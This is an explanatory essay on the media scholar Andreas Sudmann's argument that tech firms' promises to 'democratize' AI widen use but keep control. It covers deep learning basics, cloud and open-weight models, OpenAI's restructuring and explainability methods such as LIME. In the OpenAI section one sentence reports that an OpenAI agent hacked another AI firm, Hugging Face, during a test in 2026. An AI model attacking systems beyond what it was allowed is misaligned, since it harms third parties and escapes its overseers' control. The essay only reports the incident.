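# Andreas Sudmann on AI, corporate power and democratization

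## Sudmann's work and the ideas behind his argument

Andreas Sudmann is a German media scholar who writes about the history, infrastructure and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). One of his subjects is the political economy of AI, meaning who owns and controls the resources that AI needs and what power this gives them. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Machine learning at scale requires large datasets, scarce expertise and compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Sudmann argues that a few technology firms hold most of these resources, and that when they promise to "democratize" AI, they let people use it but keep control of it themselves.

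Sudmann (2019) came closest to stating this view in full in *The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume he edited. His argument is split between the introduction and a chapter on OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and neither is mainly about economics. He never developed it into a theory of how firms gain or lose power over AI. The volume also includes sixteen chapters by other scholars and an interview with the computer scientist Alexander Waibel, which present those contributors' claims rather than Sudmann's.

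### Career and writings

Sudmann trained in social sciences at Hannover and took a doctorate in media and communication studies at Göttingen in 2005. He researched digital games before he turned to AI. According to *Andreas Sudmann*, his profile on the website of the research group HiAICS, he has been a Privatdozent, a title that carries the right to teach but no chair, at Ruhr University Bochum since 2017, and he works from the media studies department in Bonn. Since 2020 he has coordinated HiAICS ("How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?"), a project of media scholars, historians of science and computer scientists. The Volkswagen Foundation gave it 1.4 million euros, according to HiAICS's *News & Events*. In February 2026, when the group was preparing its final conference, HiAICS's *AI in Research* (2026) still listed him as principal investigator and scientific coordinator.

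Only a few of Sudmann's writings concern corporate power. With Christoph Engemann he edited *Machine Learning* (2018), a German-language volume on the media and infrastructures behind the technology. He developed the OpenAI chapter from a 2017 fellowship in Bochum, published it as an essay in 2018 and revised it for the 2019 volume. That volume was the first in the book series AI Critique, which he edits with Anna Tuschling and Bernhard Dotzler. The series belongs to critical AI studies, which is research in the humanities and social sciences on the power relations, labour and assumptions behind AI. In the same year he published an essay on AI and social difference with Christoph Ernst and Jens Schröter. He returned to the theme in March 2024 with a keynote in Stockholm, "The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence. A Critique."

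Most of his recent work is fieldwork among scientists who use AI. The political economy of AI appears once in the 2026 HiAICS conference programme, among "broader issues" that also affect research. His economic argument therefore largely dates from around 2019 and reflects that period.

### How a neural network learns

Sudmann has neural networks in mind, which are machine-learning systems made of many simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Using networks with several layers of these units is called deep learning. In an image classifier, the first layers detect lines and edges, later layers detect parts such as a face or a leg, and the last layer scores each possible label.

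At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training corrects them in a loop. The program feeds in a photograph whose correct label it already has, compares the network's scores with that label and expresses the error as a single number, L. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers and calculates, for every weight w, how much L would change if w changed slightly. Finally the program shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

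new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If a weight is 0.50, the slope ∂L/∂w is 2 and η is 0.01, then the new weight is 0.48. One such step barely improves the network. Sudmann describes thousands or millions of examples, and as many rounds of adjustment, until the network gives correct answers for new data.

This procedure requires a lot of data and compute. A network with millions of weights can fit a small collection of photographs by memorising it, but it will then fail on new ones. It needs a large and varied collection to learn patterns that hold in general. Each example also requires a calculation forwards and then backwards through the whole network.

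Sudmann's own example is the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which research teams tried to classify the objects in a large public collection of photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network trained on graphics chips, which are used for computer games and do many small calculations at once. The network had about 60 million weights, and the team ran through the 1.2 million training photographs roughly ninety times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. Sudmann writes that they cut the error rate of earlier approaches by more than half, which is somewhat too high. The team reported an error rate of 15.3 per cent against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a cut of about two fifths, which was still a very large margin for such a contest.

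The underlying ideas dated from the 1940s, when researchers sketched artificial neurons, and the 1980s, when they established backpropagation. For most of the time since then, the field had treated neural networks as a dead end. The Toronto researchers mainly added hardware and scale. The episode matters for an argument about ownership because, once the method was published, advantage passed to whoever had the most data and chips.

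Google and Facebook quickly hired Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, and Google bought the start-ups DNNresearch and DeepMind. (Sudmann dates the DeepMind purchase to 2013; the deal became public in January 2014.) Sudmann finds their haste unsurprising because these companies were already collecting vast amounts of data and now had a tool to exploit it, for example by tagging the pictures that users uploaded or fitting advertisements to individual consumers. His explanation is plausible, but the same history is evidence against the idea that the firms' resources produced the breakthrough, since three academics made it on two consumer graphics cards. Concentration came afterwards, as firms hired the researchers and competitive training runs grew too large for university laboratories to afford.

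Writing with three colleagues in 2019, Sudmann explained what this means for his own discipline. Current AI depends on large amounts of media (images, texts, speech and sounds) as training data. Search engines, social networks and video sites collect this material in the ordinary course of business, so a media scholar who traces the source of a classifier's photographs will soon reach the companies that store them.

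### The media-political approach

Sudmann calls his way of asking such questions "media-political". He starts by setting aside the interface that a user sees and the particular uses of a system. He focuses instead on what he calls the infra-medial conditions of AI: the data, code, hardware, people and institutions that produce a system. The prefix "infra" refers to the fact that these mostly stay out of sight. He does not use "media-political" to mean the study of how newspapers or films portray AI, or of how politicians use it.

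Next he treats everything that shapes the system as a mediator. He takes the word from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who distinguished mediators from intermediaries. An intermediary passes something on unchanged, so its output can be predicted from its input, while a mediator alters what passes through it. Calling a dataset a mediator therefore implies that it is not neutral raw material. Sudmann adds that not every mediator is a medium in the narrower sense of something that stores, processes or transmits information. A labour contract, for example, can shape an AI system without being a medium.

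The last step is to ask what is political about each mediator. Sudmann does not answer this with a ready-made theory, since the answer depends on the problem. He notes that the makers of autonomous weapons have a strong interest in hiding how they produce them, whereas a public debate about the future of work may need every mediator to be visible. He also wants to know how computer scientists understand the politics of what they build.

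An image classifier, such as the one that sorts pictures on a phone, can illustrate Sudmann's approach, though he offers no checklist for applying it. The classifier starts with photographs that people took and uploaded, and that a third party chose to collect. In his chapter of the 2019 volume, Alexander Monea traces racial bias in computer vision to the image collections on which developers train their systems. The type of image also matters. Sudmann points out that networks began to recognise actions and gestures only after developers had trained them on hundreds of thousands of short video clips, which show movement, unlike still photographs.

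Firms then hire hundreds or thousands of crowd-workers, through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to label what each picture shows. This raises political questions about the workers' pay, the categories they must choose from, and whether they can object to those categories. Sudmann attributes prejudice much more to the people who design and label the data than to the algorithm. His evidence for this is thin. He cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist statements in 2016, but those users were members of the public interacting with a live system, not paid labellers. The design of the training process also matters. If training minimises the average error, a group that appears in one photograph out of fifty has little influence on the weights, however carefully the workers labelled it.

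Classifiers need chips as well as labels, so it matters who can afford enough chips. The owner of a classifier decides what it is for, who may use it and how to respond when it fails. Monea's case is an example of such a decision, made entirely within a company. In Sudmann's summary of the chapter, companies most often respond to racial bias by making race invisible in the system, as Google did in its photo service, and this leaves the underlying fault in place.

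The method is good at finding places where someone exercised power unnoticed, but much weaker at ranking them by importance. Sudmann holds that every mediator matters politically, so a labeller's choice of a word and an owner's choice of a market both count, and the method gives no way to show that the owner's choice matters more. An argument about corporate power needs that ranking. Sudmann bases it on remarks about the dominant position of the large firms rather than on the method, which is one reason why the economic side of his work remains a set of observations.

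### Machines, work and inequality

*AI and the Imagination to Overcome Difference* (Ernst, Schröter and Sudmann, 2019) examines economic power through its effects. It argues that people have long imagined AI as a universal technology that removes differences between languages (through machine translation), between human and machine labour, and between human and machine decisions (in autonomous weapons). The part on labour describes several visions of a world without work, from a capitalism that carries on without human beings to a society that machines have freed from drudgery. The three writers regard most of this as speculation.

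Ernst, Schröter and Sudmann think a less dramatic outcome is more likely. They quote the economist Jens Südekum, who in 2018 expected automation to bring greater inequality and stagnating real wages for middle earners, but not mass unemployment. If so, talk of the vanishing difference between worker and machine may hide the differences between rich and poor and between the Global North and the Global South. If AI one day makes production in rich countries cheaper than low-wage labour abroad, companies will bring production home, and people in poorer countries will lose jobs that were often underpaid or dangerous but were still their living. The three present this as a possibility and do not estimate its size. Their warning concerns who loses income and does not address who owns or controls the machines. It does, however, counter the habit, which Sudmann also criticises elsewhere, of talking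 about "humanity" as a single party with a single interest in relation to AI.

### What Sudmann means by democratization

Sudmann finds the word "democratization" both vague and concrete, because people use it for many different things yet feel that they know what it means. In the 2019 introduction, he defines it broadly as the realisation of an ethic that includes political information, willingness to criticise and social responsibility, together with a political culture "critical of authority, participative, and inclusive". He calls it an interventionist practice, something that people do to a society or to one part of it, such as technology. He also warns against treating democracy as a purely positive term. Ancient Greek democracies excluded women and slaves, and today many people live for years under the laws of a country but cannot vote in its national elections.

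This definition is so broad that it gives no test for whether a given product or policy has made AI more democratic, though it does require more than making AI available. In the OpenAI chapter, Sudmann goes further by asking whether anyone can democratize AI without democratizing data in general, which would extend the issue well beyond the AI industry.

Sudmann argues that calling for the democratization of AI implies that the technology is undemocratic in itself, or at least tends strongly that way. He thinks there are good grounds for this view. Some developers aim to replace or surpass human beings, and governments and companies treat AI as a source of economic growth and geopolitical dominance. None of these aims has anything to do with equality. Biased AI systems also support this view.

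The inference holds only in its weaker form, that AI tends to be undemocratic while its present owners and sponsors set its purposes. Residents who want a more democratic town council do not suppose that councils are undemocratic by nature, and Sudmann's reasons mostly concern what people want from AI, not how neural networks work. The weaker form is also more useful for an argument about corporate power, because a fault in the technology itself would remain whoever controlled it.

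## Company tools and cloud services: access without control

The main example in the 2019 introduction is Google and Microsoft, which were offering free software, datasets and cloud computing (processing power that customers rent over the internet) and calling this the "democratization" of AI. Sudmann grants that such offers have advantages, but he objects that the firms equate democracy with wider use and keep the decisions for themselves.

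### What the firms offer and what they gain

Microsoft said it wanted to put AI into the hands of "every person and every organization". In his chapter of the 2019 volume, Marcus Burkhardt notes that the company also compared AI with the printing press. Its plan had four parts: new ways of interacting with computers, AI in every application, the same AI functions for outside developers, and computing infrastructure for hire.

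Sudmann sees two strategies in programmes like this. Firms simplify and automate AI so that people without training can use it, and they open up the resources that developers need. He mentions Google's Tensor Processing Units, chips designed for machine learning; code libraries such as TensorFlow and scikit-learn, which are collections of ready-made functions for building a system; and datasets such as ImageNet, the source of the photographs in the 2012 contest. He does not mention that some of these resources came from outside the companies. University researchers built ImageNet, and scikit-learn grew out of a volunteer project with support from Inria, a French public research institute.

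The firms also promised to use AI for good purposes, such as fighting climate change through Microsoft's "AI for Earth" initiative. Sudmann finds this awkward given the accusation that Microsoft had worked with researchers from a Chinese military university on problems useful for state surveillance. Microsoft replied that the papers had no more to do with surveillance than Wi-Fi or Windows does. Whoever was right, nobody outside Microsoft had a say in its choice of cause or research partner.

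Sudmann connects this language of accessibility and participation with pressure on the industry, and treats it as a way of responding. Facebook had just gone through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of more than 80 million users, and one of Facebook's co-founders was calling for the company to be broken up.

Sharing tools and computing resources also benefited the companies. Google required researchers who used its computing resources to publish their results, and perhaps their code. Outside developers might improve a free library at little cost to its owner, and sharing code raises a company's standing among researchers, who want people to see their work. In his chapter on OpenAI, Sudmann adds that firms release code to show off their technology, outdo one another and attract scarce talent. These benefits explain why a profit-seeking company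 would pay for such offers, though other people also benefit from the published research and better libraries.

### Where control comes in

Sudmann argues that democratizing a technology means giving people the ability to control it as well as use it. He takes the point from Vincenzo Lomonaco and Marta Ziosi's 2018 online essay, *On the Myth of AI Democratization*. Colin Garvey made a similar complaint that year in *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the companies' efforts resembled earlier "freeware" and that it was unclear whether any political idea of democratic governance informed them.

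In a later scheme, summarised in *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguishes the democratization of AI's use, development, benefits and governance. A cloud service that anyone can rent widens use, and a free library lets more people take part in development. Neither gives the public a voice in governance, which is what Sudmann means by control.

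Sudmann concludes that companies that advocate democratization must be willing, at least in principle, to restrict their own sovereignty or accept outside intervention, which he thinks is unlikely to be in their interest. He leaves open whether the state or someone else should intervene, and suspects that the question has no general answer. The emphasis on willingness is odd, because democratic control does not normally require the consent of those it controls. Sudmann himself mentions the European data protection law, which binds Facebook whether or not its managers like it. Firms that will not accept control voluntarily can still be subjected to it in other ways.

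Some philosophers doubt that more public control is desirable. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues, among other things, that such participation duplicates existing institutions and uses a lot of resources. These are reasons against mass participation in every design choice, but they apply much less to Sudmann, who asks only that somebody outside the company be able to intervene.

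### Does a firm's approval show that a reform is harmless?

Sudmann concludes that the tech giants' full embrace of a "democratic AI" strongly indicates how little the idea threatens their economic or cultural power.

A firm's approval of a reform is evidence that the reform won't hurt it only if firms are much less likely to approve of reforms that would. Often they are, but a firm may still back a harmful reform because it expects rivals to be hurt more, or because it wants to avoid a harsher measure. Sudmann's account of the pressure on Facebook fits the second motive. A firm may also misjudge its interests. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, when openness suited the company. OpenAI built on it, and when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google's managers treated it as a threat to their search business.

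The inference is also narrower than it seems. Google and Microsoft endorsed democratization in the sense of easy use, so their approval is some evidence that easy use does not threaten them. It is not evidence about outside control, which they had not endorsed. In this narrower form Sudmann's point is persuasive, though it adds little to his observation that the companies had changed the meaning of the word. As a more general caution, *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* identifies eight sceptical arguments about AI democratization that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions.

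### The case for access

People can benefit greatly from tools they don't control. Sudmann opens his introduction with the AI laboratory that Google had just started in Accra, Ghana, and with an app, built with TensorFlow, that recognises plant diseases on a smartphone without an internet connection. A farmer with a sick crop gains from this whether or not she has any influence over Google. Wide availability of some tools, such as those that give medical advice, may also help people who can't afford a professional or live too far from one. *Democratising AI*, a paper from Seger's centre, makes this point and adds that companies usually charge for their more powerful tools.

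The example also shows that "access" is too weak a word for free software. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. If Google abandoned the library, the app's developers could keep their copy and repair it themselves. A cloud customer has no such right, and has no copy to fall back on if the provider raises the price or closes the service. Sudmann puts free libraries and cloud services under one heading. Both let people use a company's tools without giving them influence over what the company does next, but only a library gives them control over their own copy.

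By 2026 the benefits had grown. Jerry Davis, writing for the business school IMD in *Will the AI revolution be democratized* (2026), imagines plumbers, coffee shop owners and home-care cooperatives in Detroit making their own software by describing it to an AI model. But he notes that they would need a product such as Claude Code, whose maker, Anthropic, has investment deals and cloud contracts with Google and Amazon, and partnerships with Microsoft and Nvidia.

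Competition may protect such users better than any promise from a supplier. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, notes that freely downloadable models limit what companies can charge for access, even if most customers never run a model themselves. Customers who can switch suppliers have some bargaining power, although they have no vote in a supplier's decisions.

In the OpenAI chapter, Sudmann calls it "perhaps short-sighted" to regard the companies as enemies of a democratic digital culture merely because they control the data and the algorithms. He considers some dangers more urgent, such as undemocratic states that use AI against their opponents, but he gives no argument for this ranking. On the same page, he says there is no good reason to expect Facebook, Google or OpenAI to protect the public from the misuse of AI. Together, his remarks about the companies support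 supervising them without assuming that they are hostile.

### Studies of code, openness and the cloud

Sudmann did not measure how much power the companies gained from their tools. Burkhardt did collect some quantitative data, in a study of how the democratization of AI worked in practice on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub's search returned at most 1,000 results per query, so he split his searches by programming language, popularity and size, and collected 211,802 public projects related to AI.

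Only 1,751 of them, or about 0.8 per cent, had at least 100 "forks", which are copies that other users make to change or reuse a project. Burkhardt then examined the 200 most popular projects more closely. Of these, 115 were teaching materials and other information, and 42 were code libraries or frameworks. TensorFlow was the most popular project. Some of the teaching materials came from companies and taught people to use their products, such as Amazon's cloud platform SageMaker. Theano, a library developed mainly by university researchers, was no longer under active development. Its team in Montreal announced the end in 2017 and gave as one reason that strong industrial players were backing competing software.

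Burkhardt concludes that corporations now intervene and compete in open-source programming, and he leaves the consequences open. He does not cite Sudmann, so his chapter is separate evidence. It is good evidence that companies shape the tools people use to learn and build, but weaker evidence of control, because attention is very unequal on most websites, whoever owns the popular items, and a count of forks cannot show who could stop a programmer from doing something.

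David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker went further in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They divided "open" AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and compute, and asked what openness achieves in each. They found that openness, at its best, lets people inspect, reuse and build on a system. It does not by itself spread power, because developers still need data, labour and compute that few organisations can afford. They also argued that free frameworks help their corporate sponsors, because what outsiders build with them fits easily into the sponsors' own systems. Their account of what the firms gain is close to Sudmann's, but they explain in much more detail how the firms gain it.

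Defenders of open source accept part of this criticism but deny that open source is to blame. *Preserving open values in artificial intelligence* argues that open source never came with a promise of democratization, that it needs political measures alongside it, and that the real problem is the wealth the large companies have amassed. The two positions are compatible, because releasing code does not cause concentration but also cannot undo it when it depends on chips and money.

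For that reason the cloud matters more than the libraries. In *Big AI* (2024), Fernando van der Vlist, Anne Helmond and Fabian Ferrari studied how AI moves from research into everyday business by examining the investments and partnerships of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and the products on their cloud platforms. These platforms offer hardware, ready-made models and finished applications together, so customers can buy everything in one place and come to depend on it. Ferrari's earlier *Forces of Neural Production* (2022) described the three firms as decentralising the production of AI while centralising its provision, so that anyone can build a model anywhere, but only on one of a few platforms.

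Cloud companies attract start-ups and academics by giving them credits. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how these credits steer recipients towards particular choices, such as building applications on the company's own models. Google's terms for researchers, which Sudmann noticed in 2019, were an early and fairly mild version of the same arrangement.

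The market is as concentrated as these studies suggest. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put Amazon's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 at 29 per cent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. Together, the three companies received more than three fifths of that spending. The figures cover all cloud computing, of which AI is a part, and leave out the chips that firms such as Meta keep for their own use. They measure dominance in renting out computers and do not directly show who has the best models.

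### Open-weight models as a test

Since Sudmann wrote, several smaller firms have given away models nearly as good as those from the owners of compute, which should not be possible if those owners control AI. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained weights, though the makers may keep the training data and code private. The best open-weight model at the end of 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

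Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index of tests and looked for the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The leading closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

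An average hides large differences between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Kimi scored 65.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5 and a closed competitor scored 65.0, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch users' forum. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached Kimi's score earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider.

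Even so, three months is a short lead for companies with so much more compute. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* described it as competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on far fewer resources. This is evidence against any simple version of Sudmann's view in which whoever owns the most chips has the only good models, but it is weaker evidence against the view that ownership brings power. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, about six months behind, was Ergo, made by Amazon, the largest cloud company.

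### A rented model and a downloaded one

Suppose an advisory service in Ghana wants a model to answer farmers' written questions about their crops. It expects 1,000 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Tokens are the word fragments companies use to measure text. The service can rent Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic or download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Renting a model is easy. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi, half the price of Opus 5.5. If both models used the same number of tokens, the service would pay about $18 a day for Opus or $9 for a rented Kimi.

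The download is free, but running the model is expensive. The journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in compressed form. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the service would need ten of them just to hold the compressed weights. That means two standard servers of eight chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A small organisation would have to rent the machines from a cloud company, and so would depend on a different company instead of becoming independent. But any company with suitable hardware can run the same weights, so the service could change its supplier and keep its model.

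The downloaded model is clearly more transparent than a rented one, within limits. Users of a rented model see only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, the service's engineers can measure the activity of every unit, test the model in private and be certain that nobody has changed it without their knowledge. They still cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer by looking at its 2.8 trillion weights, and the weights do not show which texts Moonshot used in training.

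The largest difference is in control. Anthropic can change or withdraw Opus, and its customers can only complain or leave. Moonshot cannot take back a copy of Kimi already on someone else's disk, and the service could train that copy further on local plant diseases. But the service had no part in the original design. Before the release, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data to limit misuse, and Kimi's score on the company's own hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. This may well have been the right decision, but Moonshot made it alone, and it also wrote the licence that sets the terms for everyone else.

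The service also cannot make Moonshot publish its next model. The French start-up Mistral began in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, but according to Chatham House, it withheld the weights of its Mistral Large model in early 2024. Users kept the older models but could not download the new one. Judging by his criteria, I think Sudmann would accept an open-weight model as a real improvement in access and transparency, but controlling a copy of a model does not give users control over the company that makes it.

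### Who controls the chips

Moonshot depends on other people's hardware too. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further with substantially more compute. American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese laboratories have got round this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

The sale and rental of these chips depend on what the US government allows. A Chinese laboratory that lost access to them could keep sharing its existing models but would find it harder to train better ones.

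By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If a year passed without a better open-weight model from anyone, the lag would reach 429 days. That is an upper limit for the year, since other laboratories would probably release something in the meantime. The farmers' service would still have its copy of Kimi, which would work as well as before, but its chance of getting a better model would depend partly on decisions in Washington. Through the chips, a government holds the same position towards a company that Sudmann's technology firms hold towards their users.

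## OpenAI and the demand for transparency

Google and Microsoft used the word "democratization" for their products, but OpenAI presented the whole organization as a public service, which makes it a better test of Sudmann's doubts about such promises. In *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, Sudmann (2019) asks whether OpenAI was really opening up AI, and whether anyone can open up a technology as hard to understand as deep learning.

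### The promise of 2015

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory. In its launch statement, it promised to develop AI for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. Sudmann looked for how OpenAI planned to do this and found one sentence on its website, where the company promised to publish at conferences, release open-source tools and write blog posts. Facebook, Microsoft and many other firms were already doing the same. In the introduction to the 2019 volume, Sudmann still calls OpenAI the "avant-garde" of the hype about democratizing AI, since it had even put openness into its name.

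Sudmann dates OpenAI's founding to October 2015, but OpenAI announced itself on 11 December. He also writes that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the other founders invested more than $1 billion. The launch statement described $1 billion as a commitment, and said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to figures that OpenAI published in 2024, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The laboratory was short of money for the research it wanted to do, not rich as Sudmann thought.

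Sudmann concludes that OpenAI seemed less concerned with a concrete political vision than with the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He bases this on OpenAI's mission statement and research topics. He describes the research as mostly about programs that learned by trial and error in games and other simulations, much like DeepMind's. This is weak evidence of a company's motives, and it leaves out the language models that OpenAI had been publishing since 2018, which later led to ChatGPT.

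OpenAI would have rejected the contrast between running a race and having a political vision. In a passage that Sudmann quotes, the company argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put everyone's good before its own. On this view, staying at the front of the race was the political vision. The company went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if that rival came close to AGI first. But under both statements, the public would have to trust whichever laboratory leads, with no way to overrule it.

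Sudmann finds it "quite seductive" to dismiss the whole agenda as a publicity stunt, but he would rather ask what a transparent or responsible AI would do to society, and how learning algorithms change "instrumental rationality", the kind of reasoning that looks for efficient means without questioning the ends. He is right that the founders' sincerity matters little, because sincere founders who need billions of dollars will court the same investors as cynical ones. But he also sets aside whether OpenAI did what it had promised, which is the question outsiders could most easily check, and he leaves his larger questions for later.

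### From non-profit to a $500 billion company

Sudmann noted in 2019 that OpenAI had just become a "capped-profit" company, and called this "telling". The non-profit had set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

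Even this generous limit did not last. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, OpenAI explained that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as still in control. A write-up of an event that OpenAI held the week of the change put the Foundation's 26 per cent stake at roughly $130 billion, which made the whole company worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held 27 per cent.

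Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, examined the final terms in its *November update*. The campaigners still regard the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but call it a substantial improvement. The company's directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The Foundation can stop the release of a model, and it alone appoints the company's directors. These are real powers of control, which Sudmann's account of the firms did not foresee. However, when the deal closed, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people who could halt a release were largely the people running the business.

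His judgement about the race has held up fairly well. OpenAI changed its structure twice to raise money for compute, and both times it loosened the limits on profit. But in 2023 it also gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems, while keeping the decision on whether to adopt the results. In July 2026 one of its AI agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, during a test. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A company that cared only about the race would have been less likely to do this, but the decision followed an embarrassing accident and OpenAI made it alone.

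Sudmann was wrong to think that OpenAI could not keep its knowledge to itself without destroying its identity. The company's identity has survived such secrecy, at least commercially. In February 2019, before his chapter appeared, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and did not release it until that November. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training data and hardware, citing both competition and safety. It released open-weight language models again in August 2025, but not its strongest ones.

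The founders had expected this. In January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote in a private email to Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 during its legal dispute with him. So OpenAI never quite made the promise that Sudmann tested, and comparing its words with its deeds was more productive than he expected.

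### What hides inside a network

Publishing its code can end a company's secrecy, but it does not make a neural network understandable. Sudmann calls such a network a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot understand or are not allowed to inspect. His example is Deep Patient, a program from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that predicted diseases, including schizophrenia, surprisingly well. Its makers could not explain how, and doctors need a reason for a prediction before they choose a treatment.

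Sudmann objects to treating the opacity of neural networks as a mystery. The mathematics is fairly simple, and engineers can record everything that happens in a network, which no one can do with a human brain. He takes this point from Roland Memisevic, then chief scientist of the start-up TwentyBN, who added that engineers can often find out why a network mistook a dog for a cat (certain ear shapes may repeatedly cause the error). The difficulty is that each unit's contribution depends on millions of others that are active at the same time.

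Sudmann does not settle how deep the problem goes. In the chapter he considers it less fundamental than people often claim, but in the introduction to the same volume he calls neural networks "fundamentally opaque". The chapter has the better case, since being unable to explain a network now does not show that nobody ever will. The media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi offers a stronger reason for pessimism in *Beyond Human* (2020), where she argues that human forms of representation no longer constrain how deep learning works. If she is right, any explanation that people can follow will be a translation, and may leave out part of what the network does.

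In a footnote, Sudmann cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three obstacles to transparency: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the algorithms themselves. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software may face all three at once. The supplier keeps the model confidential, the applicant could not read it anyway, and the supplier's own engineers cannot fully explain the score. Sudmann adds that laws, regulations and institutional procedures also shape what people can find out, and complains that the debate has dealt almost entirely with the technology. This is the most useful part of his account for an argument about corporate power, because a company can lift its own secrecy whenever it likes, even if its algorithms remain hard to explain.

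### LIME and the film review

Explainable AI methods try to show why a model gave a particular output. Sudmann discusses several, including LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. LIME changes the input many times and records how the output changes, without looking inside the model.

Sudmann's example is a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Suppose a review reads "A horrible script, but Daniel Day-Lewis plays the lead", and the network gives it a score of 0.60, where 1 is entirely positive. LIME deletes words and runs the network again. Without "horrible" the score rises to 0.85, without the actor's name it falls to 0.40, and without either it is 0.65. LIME then looks for a simple formula that imitates the network's scores for this review and its variants:

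g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Here z₁ is 1 if "horrible" is present and 0 if it is missing, and z₂ does the same for the name. With these scores, b is 0.65, w₁ is −0.25 and w₂ is +0.20. Real reviews have more words, and no simple formula fits a network exactly, so LIME tries thousands of variants and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's score for a variant and π(z) is larger for variants closer to the original. The user sees that "horrible" counted against the film and that the name counted in its favour.

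Sudmann denies that this explains anything "in any profound sense". LIME identifies the words that mattered but does not show the reasoning. For instance, it does not show whether the network favours Day-Lewis because critics in the training data liked his films or because his name tended to appear near words of praise. Sudmann makes a similar complaint about a system from Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that answers questions about pictures and justifies its answers. If asked whether a person is flying, it might answer no, because the person's feet are on the ground. But the system learned to give such reasons from examples that people had written, and the reasons do not describe its own calculations.

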